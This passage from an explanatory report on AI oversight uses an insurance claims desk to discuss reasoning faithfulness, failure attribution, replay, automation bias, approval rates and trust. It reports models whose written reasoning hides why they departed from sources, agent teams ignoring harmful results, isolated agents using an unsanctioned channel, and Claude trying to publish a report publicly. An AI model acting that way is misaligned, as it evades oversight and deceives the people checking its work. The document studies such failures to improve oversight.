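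Those rates are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced both. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews another study, which included DeepSeek R1 and found that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training. But that study used only hints that a model might follow to agree with the user. Other research in the review concluded that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

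*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested models without hints by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. It tested 16 models on judging the sentiment of short texts and on school mathematics. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, under 18% of the sentences changed the answer when deleted. The share was higher for models trained by trial and error to reason. A sentence that doesn't affect the answer isn't necessarily false, though, since a person can also give two good reasons when one would do.

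*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which is closer to the document reader's job, tested whether models follow source documents that their training inclines them to reject. DeepSeek-V3 mostly did. When GPT-4o failed, it typically departed from the source without mentioning it. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet reasoned that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in the output. Someone who read only that reasoning would find it responsible. To notice the problem, they would also need to see the instruction to follow the source. Two of these three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the instruction still needs to be stored.

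METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counters in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that complete faithfulness is a higher bar than most safety analyses need. It suggests treating a model's written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought (CoT), as a scratchpad for long or complicated tasks. On this view, the reasoning should be most informative where the model can't do the task without it, which is not the case when the task is to read one date.

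An insurer can test a stated reason directly. If the agent wrote that the day comes first in the date because the bill is in euros, the insurer can change the bill to dollars and rerun that turn, say 20 times with each currency. If the agent enters 2 March equally often with both, the currency probably had little effect on how it read the date. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such experiments to evaluate explanations. It describes cases where the written reasoning omitted important parts of the decision, but leaves a systematic count to later research.

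### Finding the step that went wrong

Claim A has one short log. Finding the mistake takes much longer when several agents work together for a hundred steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling these failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

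Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they count the earliest. They then tested whether a language model could find the same errors from the log. GPT-4o named the right agent most often (53.5%) when given the whole log at once, and the right step most often (14.2%) when it went through the log step by step. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step.

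Accuracy has since improved considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model draw a graph of which steps used which earlier information, then traces each suspicious step's sources and effects. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks whether each agent correctly used what it received. In the paper's example, a program correctly names Braintree and Honolulu as the answer, the next agent introduces an error by misreading this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeats the error. On the claims desk, this check would single out the agent, because the validator and the classifier used the date exactly as they received it.

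| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Average of five sets from both benchmarks | 66.8% | 57.6% |

Newer models explain only part of the improvement on Who&When. When Deng and colleagues gave one of their newer models the whole log at once, it found the right step in only 17.9% of cases. The same simple method reached 69.7% on Who&When Pro, so the newer benchmark is much easier.

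The way Who&When Pro was built may be one reason. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives each run a definite right answer, but the insertion can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two text systems in the benchmark that record reasoning. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the systems, the written reasoning stopped after the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine points.

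A step's position can also indicate whether it caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined data in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Of the 596 failures in the paper's own customer-service runs, only 66 had a decisive step that a rerun could confirm. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, so no particular step had ruined the task.

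The experts' labels are also open to dispute. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark 289 logs independently, and the experts disagreed about the failing steps in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code. A tool that identifies one culprit is useful for deciding where to look first, but an insurer shouldn't treat its answer as a finding of fault.

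### Changing one output and running the rest again

Counterfactual replay tests whether a suspected step caused the outcome, without relying on anyone's label. An investigator restores the system to its state just before that step, replaces the step's output, runs everything that follows and compares the results. One rerun is enough for a fixed program but not for an agent, because an agent's results can vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the change.

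Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by subtracting a placebo:

```
causal repair = share of reruns that succeed with the replacement
              − share of reruns that succeed with the original action
```

Suppose the insurer restores its agent to turn 4, enters 3 February, and gets the right outcome in all five reruns. When it enters 2 March again, the agent notices the mistake later in one rerun out of five. Correcting the date therefore raises the rate of right outcomes by 80 percentage points rather than 100.

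Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop. Each model chose one step in each run and proposed a single replacement action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. As a placebo, the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's original action, and 27.7% of these reruns succeeded. Without the placebo, they could have credited those recoveries to the models' diagnoses.

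One of the failures shows that a successful repair does not necessarily identify the first mistake. An agent had issued refunds for late deliveries but had not sent the customer a complete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five reruns then succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models made a change nine steps earlier, having the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none.

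Replay also requires an accurate copy of the earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test system that used no language model and whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% did. The snapshots had left out the current position in the series of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The copies had always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the fault.

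Existing systems often can't restore earlier states, and *DoVer* (2025) reports that adding this ability took considerable engineering effort. An insurer also needs a test environment, because it can't repeat a real payment to see what happens.

### Claim A has more than one cause

The insurer can replay claim A by changing one thing at a time and leaving the rest of the desk as it was.

| Change | What follows | Automatic payment? |
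|---|---|---|
| None | The validator accepts, the score of 0.12 is below 0.50, and the solver picks B and C | Yes |
| The agent enters 3 February | The validator rejects the form | No |
| The fraud threshold is 0.10 | The score of 0.12 is now high enough for a flag, so the claim goes to the officer | No |
| The solver counts the full €4,800 as at risk | The solver puts only claim A on the officer's list | No |
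| The officer has 100 minutes | The officer has time for A, B and C | No |
| The hospital writes "3 February" | The agent copies an unambiguous date, and the validator rejects the form | No |

In the three rows where the claim reaches the officer, the officer might still misread the letter and pay. But every change stops the automatic payment, so by this test the agent's date, the threshold, the solver's input, the officer's hours and the hospital's letter are all causes.

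Zhang and colleagues' rule would select the earliest mistake. That is the agent's entry in turn 4 if only the desk's programs count, and perhaps the hospital's date if outsiders count too. The rule is a convention, and its result depends on what people regard as a mistake. The threshold of 0.50 was a deliberate choice that kept 150 claims in every 1,000 out of the officer's queue. Replay shows that a lower threshold would have stopped this payment, but it does not show that the insurer should have used one. Who must answer for that choice depends on people's duties.

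Some methods divide the credit instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times, measures how far the results shift, and uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide credit among interacting steps. A Shapley value is the average difference a change makes across every possible order of making the changes. In claim A, changing either the date or the threshold first stops the payment, and changing the other then adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

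The validator might also refuse a valid claim because both the date and the policy number were wrong. Correcting only one would change nothing, but correcting both would get the customer paid. Whichever error is corrected second makes the whole difference, so each again gets a half share. These are the same shares as for claim A, where one correction would have been enough. An investigator should therefore report the result of each rerun along with the shares.

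### The minimum record

An insurer can investigate a decision only with the records it stored at the time. For every component, it should store the claim number, the time, the component's version, the exact input and output, and the source of each input. The other records it needs depend on the kind of component.

| Component | What else to keep | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Instructions, tool descriptions, model settings, tool requests and results, copies of the documents, long-term memory, random state and any stored calculations | Finding the turn where an error entered, and replaying from there |
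| Rule validator | The rules in force, the values compared and the condition that decided the case | Explaining each acceptance or refusal |
| Fraud classifier | Weights, features, score, threshold and the comparison used for attribution | Getting the same score again and testing other inputs |
| Solver | The full problem, the time limit, the rule for ties, and the proof or best known bound | Checking the list and asking why a claim was left out |

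If a supplier runs the language model, the insurer may be unable to obtain the random state or the stored calculations. In that case, the insurer can repeat the agent's turn many times and compare how often each result occurs. The record should also include the officer's decisions and which documents were on the screen.

These records contain health data, so the insurer has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. If the form had kept the hospital's "02/03" next to the agent's date, an investigator could have seen the ambiguity without opening the agent's log.

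## How people oversee each kind of component

*Oversight* is people's ability to understand, correct and stop a system. A form that showed "02/03" next to 2 March would have prevented the payment on claim A only if somebody had looked at the form and could stop the claim. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to enable supervisors to do five things. The left column below paraphrases these from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

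| Ability | Example for the claims officer |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Knowing that the agent can misread dates |
| Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Not assuming that a complete form is a correct one |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a low fraud score doesn't make a claim valid |
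| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Refusing a claim that the validator accepted |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Holding all automatic payments |

Article 14 will apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's timeline. These uses probably don't include the travel insurer's desk, but the five abilities are still a good test of the officer's job. The officer never saw claim A, so they had no chance to interpret or override anything.

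### Before, during and after use

When people can usefully step in depends on the component. Suppose the desk handles 50 claims a day, or about 12,500 a year.

Before the desk opens, people can read every condition in the rule validator, and a language like Cedar lets them prove that some properties hold for every possible form. Reading twenty conditions might take an afternoon. The solver's formulation is even shorter, but somebody should also test it on small problems with known answers. If the staff had included an honest claim with a doubtful date in such a test, they would have seen the solver leave it out and might have noticed that their formula counted only fraud. Testing takes a few hours and requires somebody who understands both claims and the formula, which can be hard to find.

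Nobody can check everything an agent might do, so people have to test a sample. If the agent makes no mistakes on 1,000 letters, the insurer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, provided that future letters resemble the test letters. At that rate, the agent could still make up to 37 errors a year. Checking the test results takes 33 hours at two minutes per letter. The insurer should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

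A manager can change the fraud classifier's threshold while the desk is running. The change takes a minute, but it affects how much the officer has to review for as long as it stays in place. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 would create three times as much review work as the officer has time for.

An agent's harness can pause before each tool call until a person approves it. Claim A would have needed five approvals. At 15 seconds per approval, 50 such claims a day would take just over an hour, which is more than the officer has, and 15 seconds is too short to compare a form with a hospital's letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop", one who monitors and steps in on exceptions as "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews overall results as "over the loop". By these definitions,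 the officer approving tool calls is in the loop and the manager setting the threshold is over the loop.

People can audit the desk's past decisions using the records it kept. Suppose the officer spends each Friday's hour auditing three claims drawn at random. If the desk mishandles 1% of claims, a year's audit of 150 claims has a 78% chance of including at least one mishandled claim. By then the desk would have mishandled about 125. An audit therefore takes little of the officer's time but is slow to find mistakes, so it suits mistakes that people can undo. The insurer can still pay a customer whose valid claim it refused, but it may struggle to recover €4,800 from somebody who has spent it.

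### How people respond to a machine's advice

A reviewer adds little protection if they mostly agree with the machine. Much of the evidence comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

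| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a working product, so the figures show how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, rather than how often they make errors in a clinic.

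Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 among students). An aid that raised accuracy by 13.4 points when right and lowered it by 4.8 when wrong would improve accuracy overall if it was right more than about a quarter of the time.

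People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people at the US Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task, answering first and then seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they were more likely to reject a correct recommendation than to accept a wrong one.

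The experiments measure different things, so comparing them is risky, but in both the X-ray and identification studies people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, which may have protected them. The insurer could easily copy this by having the officer read the date in the letter before seeing the one on the form.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on time pressure, so giving the officer more time per claim might not help.

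Article 14 tries to reduce automation bias mainly by making overseers aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides the work of reducing the bias between the makers of a system and the companies that use it. Awareness seems to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students classified invented tissue samples, and a warning reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. But an officer who knows that a machine can make mistakes still has to work out which forms contain them.

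These biases also occur when people oversee components that aren't agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a study in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. An officer could be swayed as easily by the insurer's fraud score as by the agent's form.

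### Approving a coding agent's actions

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. This could be because nearly all the requests are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

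Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action in place of a person. Its published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Adding a tester's check would have raised this only to 89.6%. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team users. The testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than with their own code. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is very low for commands that were clearly dangerous.

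The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but people seem to examine a plan more carefully than the latest of many requests to run a command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes as people gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But users who approve each step can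 reject a bad action without interrupting, so some of the additional interruptions may just replace rejections.

The study also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If a company required approval only for irreversible actions, about one call in 125 would need it. A language model classified the calls. Nearly half were for software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions might be different at a claims desk.

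### Why teams of agents checked less

A second agent can also act as a supervisor, but adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

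Teams of agents mostly chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

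Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who leave an emergency to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. They were also more likely to ignore the harmful results they did find, explain them away or treat them as another agent's job. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to four points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

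That analysis shows a correlation, and the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels. The link was also weaker for the news task. But the remedies provide separate support for the explanation:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant |
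| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 |

The safety lead was a programmer agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. It didn't increase testing, and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

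The insurer's desk has a similar gap, although a validator can't shirk. Each program handles its own part, and nobody has the job of comparing the hospital's letter with the final payment. The insurer could give one person that job and the authority to change any of the four programs.

Supervisors also can't assume that agents meant to be isolated will stay that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that such agents had communicated over an unsanctioned channel.

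### Oversight by type of component

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes the position that agents need their own oversight because they can choose steps that nobody planned. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents built on generative AI. The framework mentions other kinds of software agent, such as those that follow fixed rules, but does not focus on them.

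IMDA recommends that a person approve an agent's actions when they are high-stakes, unusual or irreversible, such as payments and sent messages. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, and the system should refuse the action if no supervisor is available. Organisations should also monitor the supervisors, for example by measuring how often they reject actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that supervisors approve everything without checking, or that the agent rarely proposes an action that should be rejected. The insurer could find out which by planting a few forms with wrong dates, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study.

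Unplanned steps are a problem in overseeing language-model agents. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. Someone listing the task's likely effects beforehand would probably not have included publishing the report. A fixed program would have stopped at the failed upload or done whatever its programmer had specified for that case.

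### Oversight by effect

The other position is that oversight should depend on what a component can change, whether people can undo it and how many people or cases it affects. For example, a solver might decide every five minutes how much electricity each power station on a grid should produce. If somebody enters the capacity of a line as 500 megawatts when it is 50, the schedules may overload that line, even though the solver correctly reports that each one is optimal for the data it received. An agent that drafts meeting notes may do something different every time, but if it can only write a draft that people will read, it can do little damage and needs less oversight than the solver.

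The AI Act partly reflects this view, since its high-risk uses include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. However, a solver without machine learning may fall outside the Act. Nannini and colleagues' advice to start with a list of external actions also supports this view. Article 14 of the Act combines both positions by requiring oversight to match a system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy.

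IMDA's framework treats autonomy as a factor in how likely a mistake is, and the scope and reversibility of actions as factors in how much harm it would do. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
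|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

The same agent gets three levels of freedom, depending only on the task. A similar table would make sense for a company that uses no agents.

The type of component still affects which oversight can work. Nobody could usefully approve the grid solver's schedules one by one, because a person can't see at a glance whether thousands of numbers are consistent. Engineers can instead review the line data, run a separate program that checks every schedule against the physical limits, and keep a fallback schedule ready. They need the fallback because switching the solver off without a replacement would leave the grid unsafe.

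### Both positions on the claims desk

A board that based oversight on component type would concentrate on the document reader, the desk's only agent. If it followed IMDA's advice and required approval for the agent's irreversible actions, Claim A would still go through, because the agent only fills in a form and another program pays, so none of the agent's actions are irreversible. If the board required approval for every action, the officer would see the date at turn 4. But going by Anthropic's data, the officer might well approve it, especially if the request showed only "2 March" and not the date as the hospital wrote it.

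The board would have no reason to examine the solver, which selected claims B and C for the officer to see. The solver isn't an agent, it worked correctly, and its formula left out every honest claim with a wrong date.

Basing oversight on a component's effect can miss the solver too. If the board ranked components by their permissions, the solver would come near the bottom, because it can't pay, refuse or change a claim. The board would see the solver's influence only by asking what happens next, and in particular which mistakes nobody will notice.

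| Component | Result of an undetected mistake | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A wrong payment or refusal, repeated if the same kind of letter returns | Show the letter next to the form, and stop claims with ambiguous dates |
| Rule validator | The same wrong decision on every similar claim | Review all the rules, and send refusals to the officer |
| Fraud classifier | Frauds that pass, or honest customers who wait | Match the threshold to the officer's hours, and check it against new cases |
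| Solver | A whole class of claims that nobody reviews | Test the formula, and keep some reviews outside its control |

A component's effects are therefore the better basis for deciding how much oversight it needs, as long as they include indirect effects through other programs and people. An agent's unplanned steps make its effects harder to estimate, which is a good reason to limit its tools before relying on human approval.

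The solver needs more attention than its permissions suggest because it chooses the evidence people use to judge the rest of the desk. If the officer reviewed only claims from the solver's list, she could go a year without seeing a claim like A, and the staff might conclude that such mistakes didn't happen. The random Friday reviews would show the officer some claims that the solver had no part in choosing. They would probably have missed claim A, since 150 reviews cover only 1.2% of the year's claims.

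## Reliance, trust and knowing what one is dealing with

An officer with one hour a day for reviews sees only a few of the desk's 50 daily claims, so the insurer relies on its programs for the rest. *Reliance* means acting on the expectation that something will perform. The philosopher Richard Holton (1994, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*) explains that a person who relies on something happening only needs to plan on it, and may still have doubts. Most philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance, and they disagree about whether anybody can trust a program.

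### Why a clock can't betray anyone

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986 with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, when we trust people we rely on their goodwill towards us, so trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down". *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) uses the Kant example to separate trust from "mere reliance".

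Holton argues that trust involves a "participant stance", the attitude people take towards those they treat as answerable for what they do. Someone who takes this stance is ready to feel betrayed if things go wrong and grateful if they go well. Most people rely on an alarm clock without taking this stance towards it.

Some accounts of trust make it difficult to count an agent as something people can trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems are not suitable objects of trust if trust requires the other party to have the right kind of motive. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the stronger view that trusting an artefact is a category mistake, and doubts that "trusting" AI has a clear meaning beyond relying on it. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) adds that anyone who ignores a robot's intentions and its understanding of the situation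 is treating it as a reliable tool, even if they call this trust.

One reply is that goodwill is too strict a requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill. *Honesty and Its Limits* discusses an account by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp in which trustworthiness is based on meeting obligations, and a machine's function can give it obligations. But a clock has a function too, so this account seems to allow trust in clocks and rule validators as well as agents.

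Another reply starts from what agents do. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that when a system sends an email or changes a file, its user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the system should have acted at all. *Limits of trust in medical AI* draws a similar distinction between reliance, which is predicting that someone will do something, and trust, which is judging that they ought to do it. However, the "ought" may apply to the people who gave the system its email tool rather than to the system itself.

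A third reply concerns betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises most later writers for dropping "or at least let down" from Baier's phrase. A user could feel let down by an agent without supposing that it meant any harm. But people also get angry with printers, so feeling let down shows only that people can take something like Holton's stance towards an agent, not that the stance is appropriate.

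Developers also disagree. According to *Honesty and Its Limits*, the people who shape Anthropic's model Claude are willing to discuss it as if it were a person, while Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to have no agency. The paper takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person.

The insurer can leave this question open. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that people can rely on something for practical reasons, for example because the alternatives are worse, but can't trust it for such reasons. Choosing software for a claims desk is a practical decision about costs and errors, so it concerns reliance. The customer whose valid claim was refused may well feel betrayed by the insurer, which had promised to pay, rather than by the software.

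### Grounds for relying on each component

An insurer can have very good reasons to rely on a component that nobody would think of trusting. For some rules and solver results, the reason is a proof, and for the fraud classifier it is the error rates measured on past claims.

The grounds for relying on an agent are its performance over varied tasks, and they are weaker because the tasks differ so much. A thousand correctly read letters are little evidence of how the agent would handle an email from an angry hospital clerk, and a general benchmark is even weaker evidence of how it would handle hospital letters. If the insurer gives the agent a new tool, the agent needs to be tested again. The insurer also has to decide whether to measure how often the agent succeeds on a single try or how often it succeeds on every one of several tries, because the two figures can differ widely.

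### How errors accumulate

*GraphFlow* argues for fixed workflows because errors accumulate over an agent's steps. If a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all 20 succeed only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. The agent would need a success rate of about 99.7% per step to finish 95% of such tasks without an error.

The calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the task. An agent can do better if something checks each step and the agent tries again after a failure. Let c be the share of failures that the check catches and r the chance that one retry succeeds. If the check never rejects a correct step, the success rate per step becomes

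```
0.95 + 0.05 × c × r
```

Over 20 steps this gives:

| Failures the check catches | Whole task succeeds, if 95% of retries work | Whole task succeeds, if 50% of retries work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| Half | 59% | 47% |
| 80% | 79% | 54% |
| All | 95% | 60% |

The second column assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. In the third column, the agent often repeats its mistake, and even a perfect check raises the success rate only to 60%. The check is still worthwhile, because it can catch the failed retries too. The other 40% of tasks then stop so that a person can deal with them, instead of ending in a wrong payment.

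An agent can recover from some mistakes without a retry. If it opens the wrong document, it may notice and open the right one. But an early mistake can also make later steps worse, as it did on claim A, where the saved form put "2 March" into the context again.

### Consistent answers and shared mistakes

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions form 136 sets of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

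The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

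These rates don't apply directly to office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Individual people who tried one question from each set were right 90.8% of the time. The test involved single answers, so it doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from a mistake. It is still relevant to a document reader, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and the hospital's letters may arrive as scans.

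The results also show that a model's failures are not independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its 97.8% score on a single try would mean that it answered about 70% of the questions correctly on all 16 tries. It actually did so on 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. The model is therefore more consistent than it would be if its errors were random, but retries barely help. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries succeeded raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

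Two copies of one model may add little protection, because they may make the same errors. If two readers each misread 5% of letters and their errors are independent, both misread the same letter 0.25% of the time. If they misread exactly the same letters, the figure is 5%, and the second reader catches none of the first's errors.

A model from another company isn't necessarily independent either. In one set of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed the same variant, while the other three variants produced 11 failures in 324 tries. In sets where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% that Kelly and colleagues would expect if each model's failures fell on a random question. For dates like "02/03", the insurer would do better to add the rule that tests both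 readings than to add another model.

### What a name does to trust and blame

People decide how far to rely on a program partly by what they think it is, so its name could matter. Two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), with 397 and 622 participants, found that the term used for a system changed how complex it seemed and how far people trusted it. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found in two studies that people consistently preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot".

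A bare label saying "AI" seems to have much less effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) bases its finding on a survey of 1,601 people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Telling them that it was an AI had no significant effect on how they saw the chatbot. Warning them that it was sycophantic, or about how that could affect them, lowered their trust slightly but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

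In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a label closer to "agent". They asked 813 managers to find errors in documents attributed to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. All three groups saw the same documents. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome.

The label did make a difference among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. When the AI was labelled an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", these managers were 7 points less accurate in finding errors, a relative drop of about 16%. They were also 22 points more likely to ask for another review, even though unnecessary requests carried a penalty. They assigned 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*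 (2026) reports the same shifts in accountability without mentioning that they come from a subgroup.

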